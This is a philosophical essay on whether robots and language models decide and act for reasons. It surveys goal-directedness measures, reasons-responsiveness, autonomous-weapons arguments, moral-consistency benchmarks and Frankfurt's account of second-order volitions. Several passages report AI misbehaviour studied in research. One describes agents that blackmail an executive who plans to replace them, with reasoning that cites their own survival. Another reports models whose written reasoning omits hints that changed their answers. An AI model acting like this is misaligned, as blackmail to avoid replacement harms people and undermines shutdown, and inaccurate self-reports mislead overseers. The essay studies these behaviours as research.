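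Including a system's creation process makes sense if we want to know what its behaviour is for. A thermostat, for example, keeps rooms warm because someone wanted warm rooms. Including that process makes much less sense if we want to know whether the thermostat decides anything, because the adapting happens before the thermostat exists. Similarly, the engineer settled what the first delivery robot would do for anyone lying on the ground before the robot met the stranger, so any decision was hers.

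The second robot's program doesn't change on the street either. It has a fixed rule that takes news about the phone as an input, so one could say that its policy changes when the phone breaks, or that it follows the same policy with a different input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) raises a related objection to *Discovering Agents*. A diagram with mechanism variables can contain an agent where a diagram of the same situation without them contains none, although both represent essentially the same causal model. This is a fair criticism of the formal definition, but only one of the two delivery robots stops helping when help is useless, however one draws them.

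### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to achieve that outcome. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for wanting cheese, and a mouse that always takes the single best route to the cheese scores highest.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. Experiments can reduce this difficulty, for example by offering the mouse some other food. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations become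 intractable when several agents respond to one another. This shows that goal-directedness can be hard to measure, but it could still exist in those cases.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability. They defined it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

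Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

To estimate what the models could do, Everitt and colleagues tested them on the parts of each task separately. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement contained some error. All of them took more measurements when the whole task was to estimate a block's height than when the estimate was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Telling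 one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

The models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues its goals weakly or that it is also pursuing another goal. In the second case, the model may still be making a decision, as people do when they choose to put little effort into a dull job.

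Later work has started to look inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which read information from a model's internal activity. It gives two reasons for not relying on behaviour. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and a system with undesirable goals may behave well because doing so serves those goals.

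For some tasks, behaviour may reveal more about how a system works inside than McCarthy's noughts-and-crosses table suggests. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. If so, a table of responses could imitate the delivery robot on one street but not a robot that could handle whatever it met in a city. The proof concerns prediction, though, and a system could contain good predictions without using them to compare its options on a particular occasion.

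### Whether agency depends on the description

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can determine whether a system is an agent until someone has made several choices about how to describe it. They call a set of such choices a frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has four properties, and they argue that each depends on the frame:

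- *A boundary.* A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. The delivery robot may or may not include its engineer.
- *Being the source of its actions.* Whether the causal test finds an agent depends on which variables are in the graph, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the graph left out the stranger's wait, the call would look like the robot's ultimate goal.
- *Having a goal.* Every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C could have the goal of outputting 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to exclude such goals.
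- *Adapting.* A fixed policy adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. They argue convincingly that agency has to be judged relative to a frame, but their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will cope with a broken phone has good reason to draw the boundary around the robot and leave out the engineer. It is also hard to think of a sensible frame in which the robot with fixed forces is an agent and the one that predicts outcomes isn't. The two robots can differ in a way that matters even if "agent" only has meaning relative to a frame.

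### Passing the test without deciding

Winfield's robot would probably pass the causal test. If someone filled in the hole and updated the robot's internal model, nothing would prompt it to head off the "humans". Yet the same robot switched back and forth between two "humans" without committing to saving either one. So a system can have a decision node without forming an intention that settles what it will do.

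The test can also miss a decision if the experimenter chooses the wrong variables. Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would tend her grave. He keeps visiting even though nobody benefits, so changing how his visits affect other people doesn't change what he does. He would pass if the graph included whether he keeps his promise, since he would go somewhere else if the grave moved. But the experimenter needs some idea of what he cares about before choosing the variables.

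None of these tests checks for experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on the one in *Discovering Agents* and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether it feels like anything to be that system.

The tests also don't show whose goal a system is pursuing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses "agency" only for behaviour that comes from the system's own objective. It argues that a language model's deceptive behaviour could come entirely from an objective supplied by its training or prompt, and that no existing experiment rules this out. But people still make decisions even though they don't control where all their goals came from.

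The causal test also does not depend on what the goal is. An engineer could reverse one sign in the second delivery robot, so that it stopped only when stopping would make the stranger wait longer. That robot would adapt to the consequences of its actions just as well, so it would pass.

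## Whether the choice is made for reasons

A robot can do what it ought to do without responding to the reasons for doing it. Suppose the delivery robot's battery dies beside the injured stranger, and a passer-by uses the robot's phone to call an ambulance. The robot stopped where it should have, but it did so because its battery died, not because the stranger needed help.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons *why* someone does something from the reasons *for which* they do it. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason why he missed it, but not a reason for which he did. He accepts that there are reasons why robots behave as they do, which come from their programming and surroundings, but it's much less clear that robots have reasons for which they act.

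Even when a reason causes the right movement, the agent may not have acted for that reason. The philosopher Brewer discusses an example from Donald Davidson, in which an exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope. She wants to be rid of his weight and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her reason for letting go caused her to let go, but she didn't do it for that reason. Something similar could happen to the delivery robot if the image of an injured person overloaded its processor and cut the power to its wheels. When the robot works normally, the injury raises the predicted benefit of stopping, which raises the total for H, which stops the wheels. That looks more like the right kind of connection, because what the robot does depends on how much good stopping would do.

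### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

The standard account of this kind of dependence comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion, and ask what it would do in other circumstances. The mechanism is reasons-responsive, in the moderate sense they think responsibility requires, if it meets two conditions:

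- *Receptivity.* It recognises the reasons there are, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an observer could make sense of.
- *Reactivity.* In at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to act differently, it would act differently for that reason.

They set a much higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them, because weak-willed people often see what they should do and fail to do it, and we still hold them responsible. They also require the mechanism that produces the choice to be the agent's own, which raises the question of whether an agent endorses its motives.

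The pattern of a robot's responses matters to whether it chooses for reasons. If a robot stopped for a grazed knee and a crushed chest but drove past a broken leg, it would be reacting to injuries, but nobody could say what it took an injury to be a reason for. The delivery robot that predicts how long the stranger will wait does better than the version with fixed forces, because only the first recognises that a broken phone removes a reason for stopping.

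But even the robot that predicts outcomes takes very little into account. If the stranger asked to be left alone, or the parcel contained insulin for someone who urgently needed it, the robot's estimate of waiting times wouldn't change. The courier that works out its obligations from rules is similarly limited, because it has rules only for drowning and for people on bridges. These machines respond to a few reasons in a narrow range of situations. A sceptic may object that they don't respond to reasons at all and only have numbers that go up and down at the right times.

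### Acting for the right reasons

The best-known argument for this objection comes from the debate about weapons that would select and attack targets without human control. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to such weapons that better technology couldn't remove. They offer two. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the legal philosopher John Danaher sets out one of them as follows:

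1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that one can reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues defend premise 2 at length. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however carefully the code was written. Danaher finds this plausible but says he isn't certain of it.

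Premise 1 is weaker. Danaher points out that a machine can learn from large numbers of examples, so nobody has to write the principles down. His reply has become more persuasive since 2015, because language models can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma in detail even though no programmer gave them rules for it. A language model's program could itself be called an exhaustive code, but its instructions are about multiplying numbers, not about promises or injuries. If human brains follow exact physical laws, they are codifiable in that sense too.

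The other objection allows that machines might make decisions just as good as people's. Their argument is roughly this:

1. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something as a reason. This requires an attitude such as a belief about what counts as a reason, or holding a consideration before one's mind as one thinks about the action.
2. Machines cannot have these attitudes.
3. So machines cannot act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
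4. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war should act for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting machines make these decisions.

Premise 1 seems roughly right if we don't read it too strictly. Someone who grabs a child about to step into traffic acts for a reason, even though she has no time to consciously consider anything. She presumably still has some belief about the traffic, and she would let go if she saw that the road was closed.

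Premise 2 is harder to assess because it depends on what a belief is. The robot that predicts outcomes has an internal state that represents a call as shortening the stranger's wait. This state changes with the evidence and affects what the robot does. If a belief is just a state that works this way, the robot has a simple one. Purves and colleagues clearly mean more than this by "belief", and two of them, with Michael Skerker, later argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life. That may be true of the delivery robot, but it is a further claim about understanding, and one can't establish it for all possible machines by pointing out that they are machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues almost the opposite, that useful military robots would have to make moral discriminations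 and respond appropriately to blame.

Purves and colleagues support premise 4 with the case of a sociopathic soldier who follows all the rules of war but isn't moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight. Critics reply that results matter more. In Danaher's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that can't use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers the point that a machine unable to act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either, as ordinary soldiers sometimes do. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection.

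This dispute is about whether to use the weapons, so someone could reject premise 4 and still think that machines never act for reasons. More importantly here, Purves and colleagues say that an autonomous landmine would choose whom to kill, without the right reasons, whereas an ordinary landmine chooses nothing. They therefore allow that something can choose without acting for reasons. This is difficult to maintain if deciding means settling a question by forming an intention, because it is hard to see how an agent could settle what to do without taking anything to count for or against an option.

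### The argument from the halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from mathematics. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti applies this result to machines that learn their moral principles from data. Such a machine has to determine whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, while staying consistent with its earlier commitments.

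His example is a military drone that has already locked its course onto an enemy base when civilians gather beside the target. The drone has to weigh destroying the aircraft against harming the civilians and breaking international law. If its calculation never finishes, the strike goes ahead, even though the drone has not decided to continue. Passamonti argues as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all circumstances and within the time available.
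2. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can establish with certainty whether the drone will reach one.
3. So nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide.
4. So the drone is not a moral agent.

Turing's theorem doesn't support step 2. It rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but people can often prove that a particular program stops. The delivery robot's program must stop, since it only calculates a short sum. Passamonti emphasises that what a machine learns from data is inscrutable, but this makes it hard to predict what the machine will answer, not whether it will stop. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, whatever it has learned. A language model could in principle keep writing for ever, but developers set a limit on length. An engineer could also make the drone abort the strike if it had no answer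 after two seconds.

Passamonti might reply that aborting because time ran out isn't deciding to abort. That is fair, and his example illustrates a real difference between deciding to continue and continuing by default. But drawing this distinction doesn't require the halting problem.

The step from 3 to 4 would also exclude human beings. Passamonti says that in an ambiguous situation a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but he gives no argument for this, and people sometimes freeze. If human reasoning is a kind of computation, Turing's theorem applies to it as it does to the drone. If it isn't, Passamonti needs to show this, and his argument would then depend mostly on the difference between people and computers. Even if people don't reason by computation, nobody can guarantee that a given person will reach a decision in all circumstances, so nobody is known to meet the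 standard set by premise 1.

### Language models that rate their options

Language models seem to offer better evidence than the drones in thought experiments, because they can write out reasons before they answer. Porter (2024) made an early attempt to use this evidence in *Moral Agency in Silico*, and claimed to find the main features of compatibilist free will in four models. Citing Fischer and Ravizza, Porter took reason-responsiveness to be the ability to recognise, evaluate and respond to relevant considerations.

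Each model had to imagine a self-driving car that would either kill two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. The model rated both outcomes from −100 to +100 and chose on the basis of its ratings. All four sacrificed the passenger. Porter then made the passenger the model's mother, and all four sacrificed the pedestrians instead. Porter increased the number of pedestrians until the models changed their minds again, and then added friends who put pressure on the model:

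| | ChatGPT-4 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians needed before the model sacrificed its mother | 8 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, with friends pleading | 10 | 5 | 500 | 30 |

The changes go in sensible directions, and in 15 of the 16 decisions the models chose the option they had rated higher. The other was a tie. The ratings look more like expressions of preference than measurements, though someone could see the delivery robot's addition in them, written out in English. ChatGPT-4 and o1-preview scored some outcomes below −100, the bottom of the scale, and o1-preview went down to −175.

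Porter also reports that the models experienced "cognitive dissonance", discomfort at conflicts between their decisions and their values. However, the prompt asked them to reflect on any dissonance they had experienced, so their descriptions of it are poor evidence of discomfort.

The larger problem is that Porter's test for responsiveness is too weak. The hypothesis would have failed if the models' choices had stayed the same in every context, but the choices changed. A choice can also change for reasons unrelated to the situation, such as the order of two sentences. To show that a model responds to the number of pedestrians, a researcher also has to show that the model's choice stays fairly constant when only the wording changes. Porter's results are best treated as an early demonstration that language models adjust their moral answers, a claim that newer studies have tested much more rigorously.

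### Changing the words and changing the stakes

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents in three simulated jobs. Each scenario ended in a single decision that both sides of the argument could defend:

- *A chemical leak.* The agent can enter a code to stop a leak, as an engineer asks, or wait for the approval its instructions require. The possible harm ranges from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.
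- *A sale.* The agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of her budget. The price ranges from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension.
- *A question about data.* A customer wants to know what a financial service does with his information. The agent can tell him or, as its instructions prefer, send him a link. The information ranges from his name to his medical records.

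Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, combined each with five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. They also ran versions with extra information that settled the matter, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. This came to 10,500 trials per model.

The overall score combines four properties. *Stability* is 1 if rewording makes no difference to how often a model takes an action. *Monotonicity* is 1 if raising the stakes moves that rate in only one direction, or not at all. For example, if the rate went from 10% to 40%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the net movement would be 70 points out of a total of 90, giving a score of about 0.78 before a correction for chance. *Decisiveness* falls to 0 as the rate approaches 50%. *Pareto viability* measures how often the model does the obviously right thing once the extra information has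 settled the matter, with 1 for always and 0 for half the time. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of these four scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

No model did well in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and scores for single jobs ranged from 0.19 to 1.00. In the worst case, rewording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one job.

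Some of the other results do count as responses to reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it was cheapest and 2% of the time when it was most expensive. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, the sort of understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity requires (although a model that never changes its answer also gets the maximum score). The versions with extra information give better evidence, because a model passes only if it acts when acting is clearly right and refrains when it isn't. GPT-5.4 got these right every time in the data job, despite scoring badly on everything else there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.43, meaning it was right in about 72% of trials. It sometimes insisted on giving the customer specific details even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors.

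Libert and colleagues conclude that no tested model expresses a coherent policy across the three jobs, and they suggest that language-model agents may not be the kind of thing that can be meaningfully aligned with human values. The first claim fits their data, but the second seems premature because, as they acknowledge, a model might have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures. One of their measures also makes the models look more arbitrary than they may be. They calculate decisiveness after averaging over the five wordings, so a model that always discloses the information under three wordings and never does under the other two has a disclosure rate of 60% and a decisiveness of only 0.04. Such a model responds predictably to the wording, which should not affect its choice, rather than choosing at random.

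People are sensitive to wording too. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. The safe programme was preferred by 72% of participants when they were told that 200 people would be saved, but by only 22% when they were told that 400 would die. This 50-point gap doesn't prove that the participants had no reasons for their answers, so the models' instability can't prove this about the models either. But several models were much less stable than the participants, even under rewordings that were meant to change nothing.

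Libert and colleagues also show why a single run can mislead. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's wording, and Porter set it to zero. In an older scenario about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 never broke them at any temperature. A model's answer at zero can therefore reflect either a firm preference or a slight lead for one option over another.

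### The same dilemma in text and in a game

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, used dilemmas from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose main characters are androids. They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The models saw screenshots and dialogue, kept notes as the story went on, and made choices that affected what happened next. In one scene, the android has to shoot another android to get information that would help protect people. Li and colleagues also gave the models this dilemma as a short text:

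| Model | Shoots, in the text version | Shoots, in the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the 12 models differed significantly between the versions, at a fairly lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The rate for o3 fell to 64.2% when Li and colleagues added the game's dialogue to the text, to 40.2% with images instead, and to 17.5% with both.

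This isn't clearly a failure to respond to reasons. A face and a plea for mercy may be morally relevant, and many human players would also find it harder to shoot someone they had just met. Li and colleagues similarly call it inconsistent that most models would let an android be destroyed to save a human, but 7 of the 12 usually refused to shoot one for information. Many moral philosophers would see a relevant difference between those cases. Whether a change in behaviour is a response to reasons depends on which differences count as reasons, which a statistical test cannot determine.

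The order of the options is an easier case, because it is never a reason to choose one of them. When a character had to decide whether to take an aggressive man's gun, o3-mini chose to take it 64.4% of the time if that option was listed first and 39.0% if it was listed second. But such effects were mostly small, and every model scored above 0.9 on Li and colleagues' measure of stability across orderings.

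Models that reasoned at length did not make steadier choices, which suggests that written reasoning doesn't reliably produce good ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.988 for stability without extended reasoning and 0.963 with it, and its choices also became less certain. In another scene, a man provoked o3-mini, which pushed him 51.7% of the time. Its reasoning included arguments both for pushing him and for putting up with him, so those arguments can't explain why it chose one action over the other.

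### Whether the written reasoning produces the choice

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far affects what comes next. The reasoning it writes before an answer could therefore produce that answer. But the model may instead have settled on the answer before it began to write, in which case the reasoning is a rationalisation. Researchers can investigate which is happening by changing what the model reads or writes, or by examining its internal activity.

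In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An expert's opinion is a good reason to prefer an answer, so a model that followed the professor did respond to a reason, even if it wrote down different ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the accuracy of the models' reports than against their responsiveness to reasons.

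Boppana and colleagues, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their internal activity while the models were still reasoning. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could do this long before the text revealed the answer. Stopping the models once the answer was clear from their internal activity cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions it cut only about 30%, which suggests that more of the written reasoning contributed to the answer. When the models wrote that they had made a mistake and changed direction, their internal activity usually shifted sharply as well. The same model can therefore reason towards an answer on some questions while rationalising one it has already reached on others.

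Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose whether to use a software tool. They could often predict the choice from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model towards the other option reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. This is the clearest evidence of rationalisation, but an early leaning doesn't show that the reasoning never matters, and choosing a tool is hardly a moral conflict.

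A more relevant experiment used a scenario in which an AI agent learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning often mentions their own survival. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) tested whether such statements mattered. The researchers rewound the reasoning to just before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and checked how the outcome changed when it wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail the executive, so its most striking stated motive was not what drove its choice. Some statements of a plan did have large effects when the researchers kept them from reappearing.

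### Choice blindness

People also give reasons that can't have produced their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand volunteers the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers didn't notice most of the swaps. They explained choices they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

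Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people how strongly they agreed with statements such as one on whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

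These results show that people, like language models, can give fluent but inaccurate explanations of their choices. If such an explanation proved that a model hadn't chosen for reasons, it would prove the same about many of these volunteers. Choice blindness doesn't prove that they chose without reasons, because someone may have opposed surveillance for good reasons on the first page and then invented reasons for supporting it on the second. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions concern how a choice would change if the reasons changed, so a person or a model can meet them while describing its own reasoning inaccurately.

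The comparison with the volunteers is closest for Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, in which researchers altered the model's choice and the model supplied a justification. It is less close for models that reason before answering, because the volunteers explained themselves afterwards, when their explanations could no longer affect the original choice. A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, and *Thought Branches* found that some of it did.

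Suppose the delivery robot gets its judged worth from a language model, which writes "the stranger is bleeding and nobody else is here" before returning (0, 4). An engineer could replace that sentence with others, rerun the model from there a thousand times, and see whether the 4 depended on the bleeding. She could also reword the description of the scene or add that an ambulance is on its way. Nobody can run these tests on the woman who stops on her way to work. We usually accept her explanation that she stopped because of the injury. She is probably right, but the choice blindness experiments suggest that her explanation is weaker evidence than it seems.

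## Whether the agent endorses and owns its motives

The woman who stops on her way to work may be right that the stranger's injury made her stop, and still wish it hadn't. She may think she is too soft-hearted and want her career to matter more to her, or she may be glad to be the sort of person who stops. The delivery robot has no such attitude towards habit, sympathy or judged worth. Harry Frankfurt thought that having such attitudes is what makes someone a person. Other philosophers add that an agent's motives must be its own, and they doubt that a machine can own motives an engineer gave it.

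### Three addicts

Frankfurt set out his account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). First-order desires are desires to do something or not to do it. An agent's *will*, as Frankfurt uses the word, is the desire that actually moves it to act. Second-order desires are about other desires, and they are second-order volitions only when the agent wants a particular desire to be its will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. The doctor therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

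Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom take the drug. The *unwilling* addict wants to take it and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to move him. The *wanton* addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which of them moves him. The *willing* addict is glad of his craving, and if it began to fade he would try to restore it.

Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, and he counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons. This limits how far his account supports the sceptic, because a two-year-old who looks at two cups and settles on the red one seems to have made a decision, if a small one. If so, the robot could lack second-order volitions and still make decisions. Its lack of them does show that it has no stake in which of its forces wins, which is a real difference between it and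 the woman.

### What a second-order volition would be in the robot

An engineer might try to give the robot a preference about what moves it by adding a rule that halves the weight of habit whenever someone is hurt. Near the deadline, when habit has climbed to 6, the rule changes the total from (6, 5) to (3, 5), and the robot helps. The rule is second-order in one sense, because it acts on a force and not directly on an action. But a camera that lowers its own sensitivity in bright light does something similar, and it has no preference about what moves it.

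The unwilling addict wants one desire to be his will but acts on another. The robot with the halving rule cannot fail in this way, because it has no representation of which force should move it. A robot with a second-order volition would represent judged worth as the force that should move it. If habit moved it instead, the robot could register this as a failure and try to prevent it next time, for example by setting out earlier so that the pressure of the deadline never builds up.

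The halving rule may also serve only the first-order aim of helping people. Suppose the robot can prepare for its next round by raising either sympathy from 1 to 3 or judged worth from 4 to 6. With habit at 6, both changes give a total of (6, 7), so the robot would help either way. A robot that cared only about getting injured people help would have no reason to prefer one change over the other. If the robot consistently strengthened judged worth, even at a slight disadvantage, that would be some evidence of a preference about its motives, provided it didn't expect judged worth to be more useful elsewhere. Lasquety-Reyes's forager has no such preference. It constantly changes its weights, but only because food makes it ill or other agents punish it.

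### How a wanton might stop being one

The forum post that proposed adding up forces argues that an agent could acquire this preference by itself. The argument is about wantons that general reasoning can come to move, where general reasoning is reasoning that applies to new situations and abstract topics, including reasoning itself. Reasoning moves an agent in this sense if, like judged worth in the delivery robot, it is the only force whose removal would change the action. Young children count, because the ability can develop later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

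1. The wanton learns to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks, and eventually it reasons about itself.
2. It notices that several forces determine its actions, that one of them is what seems worth doing, and that it would sometimes act differently if it reasoned differently.
3. It asks whether it could be wrong about what seems worth doing, and whether acting on this force itself seems worth doing.
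4. It answers with rules of thumb that it learned on other tasks, such as estimating how far it is from a goal, or thinking for longer when this reduces uncertainty.
5. It concludes that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing.
6. Acting on reliable ways of finding out what is most worth doing then seems better to it than acting partly on instinct or emotion.
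7. It judges that general reasoning is such a way. If its own reasoning isn't good enough, it tries to improve it or asks another reasoner.
8. So it prefers one of its first-order forces to be the one that moves it. It has a second-order volition and is no longer a wanton, and because of step 5 it acts morally, at least in a minimal sense.

Step 5 depends on the author's assumption that there is a class of reasoning agents which, given enough knowledge and time, agree about what matters most, and that the wanton belongs to it. The author argues for this elsewhere, but not in the post, and thinks the possibility is worth exploring even if nobody can be confident of it.

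Steps 1 to 3 describe something that happens to some people, but learning to reason doesn't guarantee it. The author expects step 3 because exploratory thinking is useful in many situations. But an agent could explore mazes inventively and never consider its own motives. The post suggests that designers could prompt the agent to consider them if it didn't do so unaided. That would repair step 3, but it would also make the result depend more on the designers.

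Step 4 seems weaker. An agent can learn to estimate its distance from water because it eventually either drinks or goes thirsty. It gets no comparable feedback on whether it is closer to knowing what is most worth doing. Its rules of thumb might carry over to this question, but it has no obvious way to find out if they don't.

The post offers two routes to step 6. On the first, the agent notices that emotions and habits interfere with its actions much as bad reasoning would, unless they help it do what seems most worth doing. But people don't always regard their emotions as interference. Someone visiting a friend in hospital may want to be moved by affection rather than by a conclusion that visiting is the best use of the afternoon. The post's exception for helpful emotions can probably cover this case, since being moved by affection may be part of what seems most worth doing. The visitor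 would still have a second-order volition, but it would be to act from affection. So the claim that a reflective agent stops being a wanton seems more secure than the claim that it comes to prefer reasoning as its motive.

The second route is a kind of wager. If some things are good or bad in themselves, it seems best to act on that, and if nothing is, it doesn't matter what the agent prefers. An agent could dispute the second claim. Even if nothing had value in itself, the woman might still care about her friends, and then it would matter to her whether she stopped acting on that care.

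The assumption about convergence mainly supports the moral half of the conclusion. An agent that concludes that collecting stamps matters most could follow the first route and come to prefer careful reasoning about stamps over its other impulses. It would then no longer be a wanton, but it wouldn't be moral either. The assumption also affects step 7, because part of the post's evidence that the agent's reasoning is fairly reliable is that it reached the right conclusion about suffering. That may reassure a reader who already agrees about suffering, but it doesn't give the agent an independent check, since the stamp collector could equally trust its reasoning for having discovered the importance of stamps.

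The author expects readers to doubt some of the steps, but thinks the account only has to be approximately right. If one piece of reasoning fails, the agent may reach the same conclusion by another, and something similar seems to happen in people, especially ethical philosophers. This is a sensible attitude for someone trying to build a well-behaved machine, but ethical philosophers are a doubtful example. In 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, eating meat and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters but behaved no better overall.

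### An agent that revises its own values

An earlier post from December 2023, *Free agents*, describes a related design in more detail. The agent models the world as possible states linked by actions. Each state has a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The post calls these numbers the evaluation, and the designer chooses their initial values. The agent also has "mental actions", which change the contents of a private workspace, and it learns to reason by trying them out. Its reasoning can then change the evaluation, and so affect what the agent pursues as well as how.

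The post describes a simple robot to show that nothing mysterious is involved. The robot starts with programmed rules. It also stores beliefs about what is valuable, such as that yellow is the most important colour, but these don't affect its actions at first. Then a monitoring mechanism begins to compare its actions with these beliefs. When the mechanism detects a contradiction, it saves an action that fits the belief better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation arises, and overwrites the old rule. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones. If its beliefs came from learned reasoning instead of the programmers' silly rules, the robot would be a free agent.

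This mechanism comes closer to a second-order volition than the halving rule does. The robot can hold its belief about yellow for months while its rules keep making it choose red, so what it values can differ from what moves it. But the mechanism gives the beliefs priority only because the designers built it that way, and the post concedes that one could call such an agent less than completely free.

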